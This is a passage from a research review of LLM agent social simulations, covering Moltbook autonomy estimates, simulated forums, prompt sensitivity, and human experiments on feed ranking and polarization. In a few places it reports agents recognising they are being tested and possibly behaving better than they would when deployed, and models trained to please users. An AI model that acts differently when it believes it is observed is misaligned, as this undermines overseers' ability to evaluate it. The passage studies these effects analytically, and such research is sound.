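In Moltbook's first days, screenshots of agents founding a religion, claiming consciousness and denouncing humanity spread around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how many of these phenomena began without human involvement. An agent that follows its heartbeat schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals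 divided by their mean. For example, intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30.

Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged another, and the origin of the last was unclear.

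Evidence from a 44-hour outage supports using irregular posting times to identify agents that people operate directly. After the restart, agents needed new credentials, which their owners had to set up by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, as expected if people were operating them directly.

But an agent can post irregularly without human influence. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at least three out of every four times it wakes. The change of schedule on February 5 probably fell within Li's 14 days and would have made posting even less regular. An agent that posted every four hours for six days and every half hour for the next six would have a coefficient of about 1.24, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced even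 though it never missed a scheduled post. The 15.3% share of autonomous agents is therefore probably too low.

*Form Without Function* found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents and concluded nearly the opposite, that they were automated scripts. Their typical intervals were under four minutes, too short for a person to be prompting each post. Irregular timing alone can't distinguish a person typing instructions from a script that posts in bursts, like the one that probably flooded Moltbook with offers to trade votes. It also can't show whether a person wrote a post or only told the agent to write one.

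Evidence other than timing also points to human involvement. Li recounts that journalists at 404 Media found a security flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents.

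*Form Without Function*, by contrast, reports that almost every agent with a linked X account was the only agent linked to it, and concludes that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. Li found that four accounts with closely coordinated timing wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

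Li also cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory that positive sentiment on Moltbook fell by 43% in its first three days. More than 150,000 agents registered in that time, and these newcomers, with different owners and instructions, could account for the whole decline without any escalation.

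## How simulations compare with real users, and how stable their results are

Researchers can run controlled experiments in simulations that they cannot run on live networks of agents. How much to trust a simulation depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know how its users would react to a new feed needs agents that behave like people. A researcher who argues that ranking by likes makes agents hostile needs a result that holds when the prompt is reworded. Anyone worried about thousands of AI accounts on a real network needs to know how those accounts will behave, which may be nothing like how people behave.

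Researchers can therefore ask three separate questions about a simulation: whether it matches people, whether its result holds under small design changes, and whether it predicts the behavior of deployed agents. Success on one is little evidence of success on the others. Researchers can tune a simulation until its average toxicity equals that of a real forum, but the average may still double when someone rewrites the personas. A result can also hold for every model and every wording but be false of people, if language models share a habit that people lack.

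### A copy of a Voat forum

Tomašević and colleagues made one of the most careful comparisons with real users. They recreated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site with a largely right-wing audience, and compared their 30 simulated months with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

| Average per 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
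| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity, all content | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The simulation had about the right number of users and opening posts, and its overall toxicity was only a fifth too high because two errors partly cancelled out. Its opening posts were almost four times as toxic as those on Voat, the real forum, while its comments were about 15% less toxic. On Voat, a comment was on average six times as toxic as an opening post, compared with 1.4 times in the simulation. Most of the hostility on Voat appeared in replies, whereas the simulated agents were often hostile in their opening posts.

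Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but toxicity didn't rise any further as threads grew deeper. The correlation between toxicity and depth in a thread was 0.122, and all of it came from the difference between opening posts and comments. Shuffling the depths at random still gave a correlation between 0.121 and 0.127.

The simulation by Tomašević and colleagues is weak evidence that agents don't escalate. Threads averaged only 2.5 items, and the agents had no memory and saw at most three earlier items in a thread. A quarrel could hardly build up under these conditions, as the researchers acknowledge.

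The researchers also don't claim that the platform produced the toxicity. They gave some personas a propensity for toxicity and used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model. In a separate ten-day test, average toxicity fell by 46.7% with neutral personas but changed little when only the political leanings were removed.

The simulation also spread activity too evenly across users. In a typical month on Voat, the most active 1% of users wrote 30.4% of the opening posts. In the simulation, the top 1% wrote 5.1%, probably because no agent could take more than ten actions per round. The simulation had no equivalent of the few prolific and hostile users who can set the tone of a real forum.

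### Agents modeled on real users

Starting from better data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used Twitter data from Italy's 2022 election to give each of 100 agents a political coalition, an activity level and an average toxicity based on real users. The simulation ran for 21 virtual days on uncensored Llama models, with ten runs for each combination of model, feed and starting network.

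The researchers then checked whether the coalitions that were most hostile to one another on Twitter were also the most hostile in the simulation. About 97% of the correlations for toxicity between coalitions were not statistically significant. If the simulation had no relation to reality, about 95% would not be significant, so the agents did no better than chance. For toxicity within coalitions the share was 98%, but that figure means little because there are only four coalitions, and a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The correlations between coalitions use twelve points, so they only have to exceed 0.58.

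Toxicity also varied less among the agents than among real users, and the agents' opinions generally drifted toward neutral. Piao and colleagues had found the opposite, with almost no neutral agents left on gun control. Their agents had to write messages to persuade a partner. Composta and colleagues attribute the drift toward neutral to the fact that their agents had no built-in psychological bias, such as a preference for information they agree with. Someone who knew only one of the two simulations could easily mistake an effect of its setup for a general tendency of language models.

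Agents can also exaggerate the traits of the people they imitate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* selected 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US election and had six models reply to the same tweets that these people had replied to. For each person, the models received only a number for political leaning in one version, and the person's biography and 30 of their tweets in the other.

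About 5% of the people's own replies were toxic, meaning that Perspective API scored them above 0.6. Toxicity, which was rare without the tweets, exceeded this rate in Google's models when the prompt included them. To see whether an agent was more toxic than the particular person it imitated, the researchers ranked each reply against that person's tweets:

P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets with toxicity of t or less) / 30

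Here t is the toxicity of the agent's reply. If an agent imitated the person faithfully, its values of P would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For nearly all models they were concentrated above 0.5, and for Google's models they peaked at 1, which means many of their replies were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 tweets.

The simulations exaggerated political identity too. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral when it was given only their leaning, compared with 13% when it was given their tweets. The rainbow emoji, which is associated with progressive politics, appeared almost 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones.

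### Why agents can be both too polite and too extreme

Companies train their models to be courteous and inoffensive, and this training still affects a model when it plays a role. An agent with a thin persona therefore tends to write milder posts than the person it represents. Training to please users may also make agents agree with one another too readily. These effects can make a simulation of an angry forum understate conflict, which is why Tomašević and colleagues chose an uncensored model.

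A detailed persona has the opposite effect. It shows the model a person's most distinctive traits at every decision, which is probably why removing partisan lines reduced separation so much in the experiment by Michailidis and colleagues. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* suggests a further explanation, that models learn to rely on slogans and labels because these words strongly predict the text around them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

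These opposite errors differ in size between models and prompts, so researchers can't correct them with a fixed adjustment. They can also make a test of escalation misleading. If safety training keeps an agent's toxicity near zero whatever it is rewarded for, finding no escalation shows only that this model is hard to make toxic. If a persona makes the agent extreme from the start, it has less room to escalate. Running the same experiment on an ordinary model and an uncensored one would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

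Readers also notice the politeness. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. They chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 66% when GPT-4o had written the generated conversation and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Of the 58 most accurate participants, about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, and a fifth mentioned excessive formality.

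Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to spot. But even a perfect score on this test would show only that the text is believable. Every post in the simulated Voat could be convincing, and hostility could still appear in different places than it did on the real site.

### An audit of 576 studies

Many simulations also give the agents strong hints about what the researchers expect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles for studies that draw conclusions about human society. The percentages below exclude studies that didn't report enough detail.

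| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the study is testing | 37.7% |
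| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data on people | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models and 39 papers. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve, but the two sets of papers differ, which could explain part of the increase. Also, a model that can identify a study's purpose when asked may not think about it, or behave differently, while taking part.

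The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents toward the expected result. The share varied widely by model, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagging 27%. The models' agreement with human reviewers was moderate on average, and they often classified ordinary personality descriptions as steering. Steering is common, but the exact share is uncertain.

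The strongest evidence comes from five experiments that the auditors repeated with changes to the design. In one, on the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias because people often do. Without that line, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents originally formed friendships and enmities as social balance theory predicts, for example by sharing a friend's enemies. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading a list, the share of groups of three that were balanced fell from 61% to 34%.

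In a version of the telephone game, messages had stayed fairly accurate as they passed along a chain of 15 agents told to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the messages deteriorated faster, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of agents told to be inaccurate. A fourth experiment had found that agents follow the majority. This effect shrank, and in some settings disappeared, when agents joined a discussion instead of reading how many others had chosen each answer.

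In the remaining experiment, on a growing network, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers couldn't see how many friends anyone had and had to choose their friends after talking to the agents.

Under the audit's principles, the fake news and social balance effects shrank by about 40%, although according to its abstract, reported phenomena often vanish or reverse. The change to the majority experiment made it less like social media, where users see counts of likes and followers, so the revised experiment doesn't undermine the song experiment by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, in which the counts came from earlier agents' choices.

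### The same persona in a different format

The layout of a prompt can affect the result even when the prompt is neutral. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents with personas described as strategic play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bullet list intended to have the same meaning.

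The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters.

Ye and colleagues also measured how interaction changes this sensitivity:

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

S_LLM is the effect of the format when two agents play each other, and S_fixed is its average effect when an agent plays opponents that follow a simple rule, such as always cooperating. A is S_LLM minus S_fixed. For GPT-5.2, A was 75.2 − 27.1 = 48.1 points. One agent's defection provokes the other, so a small initial difference can grow. For DeepSeek, A was −8.8 points, so interaction reduced the effect. Testing agents one at a time can't show how a group will react to a change in the prompt.

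The researchers then simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they changed GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, agents took the same type of action, such as posting, replying or staying silent, in 99.7% of cases, but they chose the same target for replies and reposts in only 55.1%. With prose, agents interacted more with opponents, and a score for the tendency to interact with like-minded agents was 0.194 lower. This difference was larger than the 0.145 increase that Ye and colleagues had produced in an earlier paper by giving agents more like-minded neighbors at the start. Persona format had no significant effect on this score for Claude Haiku or DeepSeek.

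Conclusions about robustness may depend on the details of the experiment. In the May 2026 paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents a longer feed raised the score by 0.030, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In the October paper, feed length had almost no effect (0.001), while activity had a significant one (0.068). The October paper compares pairs of runs with the same random seed, which makes small differences easier to detect. That might explain why the effect of activity became significant, but not why the effect of feed length nearly disappeared.

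A result that changes with the simulation's settings can still be informative. If an echo chamber forms in one kind of network and not in another, the simulation may have identified a real condition for echo chambers. But if a result depends on whether the agents' instructions use bullet points, it shows only how the model responds to formatting, because bullet points have no counterpart in the society that the agents represent.

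### Agents that match people only at the start

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) tests both how closely agents match people and how stable their results are. It runs 12 open-weight models through economic and coordination games for which there are good data on people. None of the games involves social media, but several last many rounds, so they show whether agents change over time as people do.

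In the public goods game, four players receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. A player earns

20 − c + 0.4 × C

where c is the player's own contribution and C is the total from all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. But each point costs the contributor 0.6, so an individual does best by contributing nothing. People typically start by giving about half their points and end at about 15%.

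Eight of the 11 models with complete data started close to the human level of contributions, but none was close by the tenth round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change and only one contributed less. A simulation of escalation could fail in the same way, by matching the toxicity of real users in the first round but not how it changes afterward.

Institutions can also affect simulated agents and people in opposite ways. People contribute more when they can pay to punish those who don't, but this option reduced final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. A platform that tested moderation policies on such agents might therefore misjudge whether a policy would help or harm.

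Bin Tareaf then varied the experimental setup while keeping the rules the same. Reversing the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Format changes like this one altered behavior significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while content changes, such as adding a selfish persona or a request to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. The request to reason, which many researchers would consider harmless, lowered cooperation by 99 points in one model.

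The benchmark also tests whether models merely repeat published results. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more points than accepting it. Only one of the 12 models consistently refused these offers, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Among the others, Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30, close to the cutoff for people in the normal game, and lost points by accepting 33 and 37.

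Bin Tareaf concludes that such societies currently support exploratory claims, and that the formation of shared conventions is the one finding that is also robust. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and all but one ran without extended reasoning, so frontier models might do better. But model size can't fully explain the instability, because GPT-5.2 reacted just as strongly to the format of its persona.

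### Predicting deployed agents

A simulation meant to predict what AI accounts will do on a real network needs to resemble the deployment, with the same models, instructions, memory, feed and audience. Its agents don't necessarily need to behave like people, and *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of what a group of machines does.

Survey-based personas can make a simulation less accurate for this purpose, because agents with such personas mixed across political lines less than agents on Chirper.ai did. An uncensored model would also be the wrong choice for predicting ordinary commercial agents, though it might suit a simulation of a propaganda campaign, whose operators can choose any model.

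Instability matters just as much here because the thousands of people who set up agents will write their instructions in different formats. If the format alone can change cooperation by 75 points, deployed agents will probably vary a great deal, so a forecast should cover many plausible prompts instead of one. An agent that detects it is in a test may also behave better than it would on a real platform, so a reassuring result may not carry over.

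The simulated audience also has to match real users, and El and Zou compared theirs with people only for sales pitches. The most convincing test would be to forecast the effect of a real change. Before a network like Moltbook changes its posting limits or instructions, researchers could simulate the change, publish the expected effect on toxicity and compare it with what happens.

### The case for simulations, and uses that survive the criticism

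Anthis, Liu and colleagues defended the method in 2025 in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept that results so far have been limited, but argue that five obstacles can be overcome: answers less diverse than people's, bias in portraying particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike results produced by processes unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They suggest richer descriptions of people and training on social science data, and consider simulations already useful for pilot and exploratory studies.

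Later evidence supports part of this defense. In the song experiment, more capable models followed the crowd less. But progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. Richer descriptions that included people's own tweets made the agents in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* more consistent with those people's politics but also more extreme, and more capable models may be better at recognizing experiments.

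A simulated pilot study avoids most of these difficulties because nobody relies on its numbers. Before paying for an experiment with thousands of users, a researcher can use agents to find confusing instructions, check whether a feed runs out of posts, or choose which of ten ranking rules to try first. A mistake at this stage wastes some time, but the conclusions still come from the experiment with people.

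Simulations can also show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect in a specified world. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, add one sentence describing a behavior to each agent's profile and compare the outcome with a matched run without it. They repeat this with several models and many wordings. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of the 23 behaviors tested had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

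The results still depended on wording. In a public goods game, different sentences expressing a dislike of inequality moved contributions in opposite directions. Anyone who tested only one sentence would have reported its effect as the effect of disliking inequality. The method at least reveals this disagreement, and Liu and colleagues present it as a way to choose explanations to test later with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

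Checking when behavior changes can help identify the cause. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, some rules altered contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did, so imitation couldn't have caused that change. The same check is useful for escalation. If agents that compete for likes are already more toxic in their first post, the cause is the prompt, since no likes have arrived yet.

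How much checking a result needs depends on what someone concludes from it. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks on exploratory ideas, broader checks on causal claims and the most demanding checks on policy advice. To answer the objection that full testing is too expensive, they suggest that researchers vary the features most likely to affect the claim and state which ones they didn't test.

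### A checklist for claims of escalation

A study that reports escalation among agents is more convincing the more of these conditions it meets:

- It has a control condition that differs only in the reward or ranking in question.
- It repeats every condition in several complete runs and compares runs rather than individual posts.
- The effect appears in models from several companies, including recent ones. If toxicity stays flat, the researchers have also tried a model without strong safety training.
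- The prompt is neutral, and the effect remains when the researchers reword the instructions or change the format of the personas.
- People have checked the measure of harm on posts from both conditions and from early and late rounds.
- The comparison data suit the claim. A claim about people requires human data on change over time, because a matching average isn't enough. A claim about deployed agents requires records from a network where such agents are active.

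## Experiments with people on ranking and polarization

Much of the concern about escalation rests on the assumption that hostile posts attract engagement from people, so a feed ranked by engagement spreads them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. This correlation can't show what the ranking adds, because users may have chosen to follow hostile accounts. Later studies that compared or altered people's actual feeds partly support the assumption, but they found only small effects on readers' feelings and didn't test whether writers adapt.

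### What Twitter's algorithm selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for the same people. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the US installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement feed scored higher.

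| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings toward political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings toward own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
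| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so people apparently engage with political posts they would rather not see. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results, which makes it less likely that readers were merely projecting their own politics onto the tweets' authors.

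The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of ranking, because Twitter's algorithm also added tweets from accounts the user didn't follow. Some of the extra anger may have come from those tweets.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each reader's roughly 20 tweets by whether the reader wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

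### Which reactions the algorithm counts

A feed can favor posts that people dislike if it counts an angry reply as engagement. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm favored ones that slightly conflicted with the user's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

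Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but showed almost no such preference when replying. According to code published in 2023, Twitter's algorithm can give a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If it counted only these two reactions, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply would score 0.175 and rank higher.

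Users who reply to object may therefore cause the algorithm to show them more posts to object to. Epstein and colleagues proposed this loop as an explanation but did not test it experimentally. Their data on individual behavior include 961 likes, reposts and replies, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. A post can also conflict with someone's values without being hostile.

Usman and Williamson's feed ranked posts by likes alone, so agents couldn't help spread a post by objecting to it. The feed in the simulated Voat forum counted dislikes as engagement, which is closer to the process that Epstein and colleagues suspect.

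### More and less hostility on X

A tweet can irritate readers without changing how they feel about the other party in general. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested for a change in that general feeling. *Science* published the paper in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

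The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a browser and saw some political content. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The software left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91% relative to a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

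Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Less hostility in the feed raised this rating by 2.1 degrees (95% interval about 0.2 to 4.1), and more hostility lowered it by 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8), so either effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Participants also felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while reading the less hostile feed, and about 5 points more angry while reading the more hostile one, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

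Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between the parties. This comparison makes the effect sound large mainly because the national trend is slow, at less than one degree a year. The trend has also lasted for decades, whereas the researchers measured their effect the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long it persisted.

In their data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm could therefore spread hostility simply because it favors political posts. However, participants who saw more hostile posts had a reshare rate of 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and those who saw fewer had a rate of 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a sizable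 effect, since even a doubling of the reshare rate didn't reach significance.

### Five alternative feeds over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives:

- Posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning rank higher, according to scores from Perspective API.
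- The same ranking also moves insults, outrage and similar content down.
- Posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans replace other political content.
- Political posts that a language model expects both parties to value replace other political content.
- News from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum appears among the other posts.

Averaged over the five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth toward the other party alone. The 1.5 degrees partly reflects participants cooling toward their own party, so their feelings toward the other party warmed by less than that.

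Taken individually, only two of the alternatives significantly reduced hostility. Adding news lowered the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and raising constructive posts while lowering hostile ones reduced it by 0.042. Raising constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but this result did not differ significantly from that of the version that also lowered hostile posts.

The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. They had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If the alternatives had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one result would pass the usual 5% threshold. The reduction in hostility passes that threshold but not the stricter 1% one, so by itself it is modest evidence. It is more credible because the estimates for all five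 alternatives were in the same direction and the experiment on X had found a similar effect.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, particularly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Their daily use barely changed, falling by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit and rising by 19 seconds on X. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, removing toxic posts reduced the time people spent on their feeds. The new result suggests that X could show less divisive content without losing users' attention.

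The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing the platforms themselves could have a larger effect. Smaller experiments also suggest that the choice of ranking matters. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and another algorithm made participants' factual judgments more accurate than engagement ranking did.

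### Switching the algorithm on and off

Some experiments turn the ranking algorithm on or off rather than changing what it favors. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off did not measurably change hostility between the parties. Experiments with Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election had also found no effect from a chronological feed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports a similar result from three experiments with slanted and balanced recommendations on YouTube.

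The algorithm did affect other political attitudes. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so its influence continues after they turn it off. They acknowledge that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

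If their explanation is right, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm has already had. Piao and colleagues' attempts to repair a simulated network have the same problem, since they changed agents' partners after the network had polarized.

On X in February 2023, individual tweets chosen by the algorithm made people feel worse about their political opponents, but seven weeks of using the algorithm that summer did not change general hostility. This may be because reactions to individual tweets fade, or because too little of the feed is hostile for the effect to accumulate. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to hostile posts directly, so their experiment had a better chance of finding an effect. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommendation systems, also found more evidence that these systems create conditions associated with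 polarization than that they change people's attitudes.

### People among language model agents

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), each human participant spent ten minutes on a platform resembling X, where 30 agents running on GPT-4o-mini had been discussing universal basic income. The agents had written all their posts and comments beforehand and didn't respond to the participant, so the participant couldn't get into an argument with them.

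Some participants saw agents with extreme opinions who wrote emotionally and with great certainty. Others saw moderate agents who admitted doubt and engaged with opposing views. The researchers also varied whether the recommendations were balanced, 70% in favor of a basic income, or 70% against it. Afterward, participants rated the discussion on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Perception of the discussion | Polarized agents | Moderate agents |
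|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotionality | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Importance of group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Bias | 3.51 | 2.92 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but participants' own opinions about a basic income didn't change significantly. The ratings mostly confirm that people noticed differences the researchers had built in, since they had prompted the agents with strong opinions to show more emotion and certainty. Donkers and Ziegler report 122 participants, but their engagement figures (946 interactions, or 6.91 per person) imply 137.

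While preparing the platform, the polarized agents wrote an average of 5.47 comments each and the moderate ones 1.60. People commented less in the polarized discussion than in the moderate one, averaging 0.28 and 0.77 comments each. The agents' behavior followed from a formula that makes those with strong opinions more active and lets strong disagreement prompt a comment. Donkers and Ziegler point out that most participants had moderate views on the topic, so they may not resemble the people who argue about politics online. But a simulation that used this formula for ordinary users would have wrongly predicted more comments in the polarized discussion.

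### Direction, size and time in the simulations

The results of simulations and experiments with people sometimes point in opposite directions. Twitter's chronological feed was less partisan than its engagement feed, but on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, chronological order strengthened the link between an agent's partisanship and its reach. The Twitter result describes the posts in a feed, while the simulation result describes the success of the accounts that post. Still, a company that relied on the simulation might conclude that chronological order helps partisans, even though the Twitter data suggest that it reduces partisan content.

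Michailidis and colleagues' agents overstated the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 15 degrees, ten times the 1.5-degree change that Stray and colleagues measured in people. Comparing two simulated feeds may cancel part of this error, but only if exaggerated partisans respond to a change of feed as real partisans do.

Simulated time is also hard to convert into days. An agent on Larooij and Törnberg's platform sees only about 200 posts in a full run, while participants in Piccardi's experiment saw an average of 158 a day. By this measure, a run covers little more than one day of reading, although the agents build an entire network of followers in that time.

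### Why these experiments can't detect escalation

Each experiment on a real platform changed what a small number of readers saw, while authors kept writing for everyone else. If one in 10,000 of an author's readers takes part, the author's likes hardly change, so the author has no new incentive to write differently. Escalation would require authors to learn over months what earns engagement, and these studies didn't follow authors through that process.

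Comparing two feeds at a single time can hide escalation. Suppose authors have responded to likes by becoming angrier, raising the average post from 2 to 4 on an anger scale. If the algorithm then selects posts that average 5, its feed is only 1 point angrier than the chronological feed, although engagement ranking has raised the anger readers see by 3 points. Milli and colleagues recognize that such learning could make the long-term effects larger than the ones they measured.

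Readers may also change what they write even when they aren't trying to get likes. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. If people mistake an unrepresentative feed for what is normal, they may start to write like the posts they see. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, which could show whether people who read milder posts also write milder ones. But the people who read the participants' posts still had ordinary feeds, so the data can't show how writers respond when milder posts earn more attention.

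Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform changed its ranking, creators would adapt, which would make the effect larger. To test this, researchers would have to change the ranking for most of an author's audience. For example, they could randomly assign entire Reddit communities to different rankings and measure the tone of the same authors' posts for several months before and after the change.

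## Rewards and rules that reduce escalation

Platforms can make harmful posts less rewarding by changing how they rank posts or by penalizing accounts caught posting them, and developers can change what they reward in training. Researchers have tested all three approaches on language models, but the main test of penalties used a simulated marketplace, and none of the tests had competing agents write for real readers.

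### A prosecutor rewarded only for persuasion

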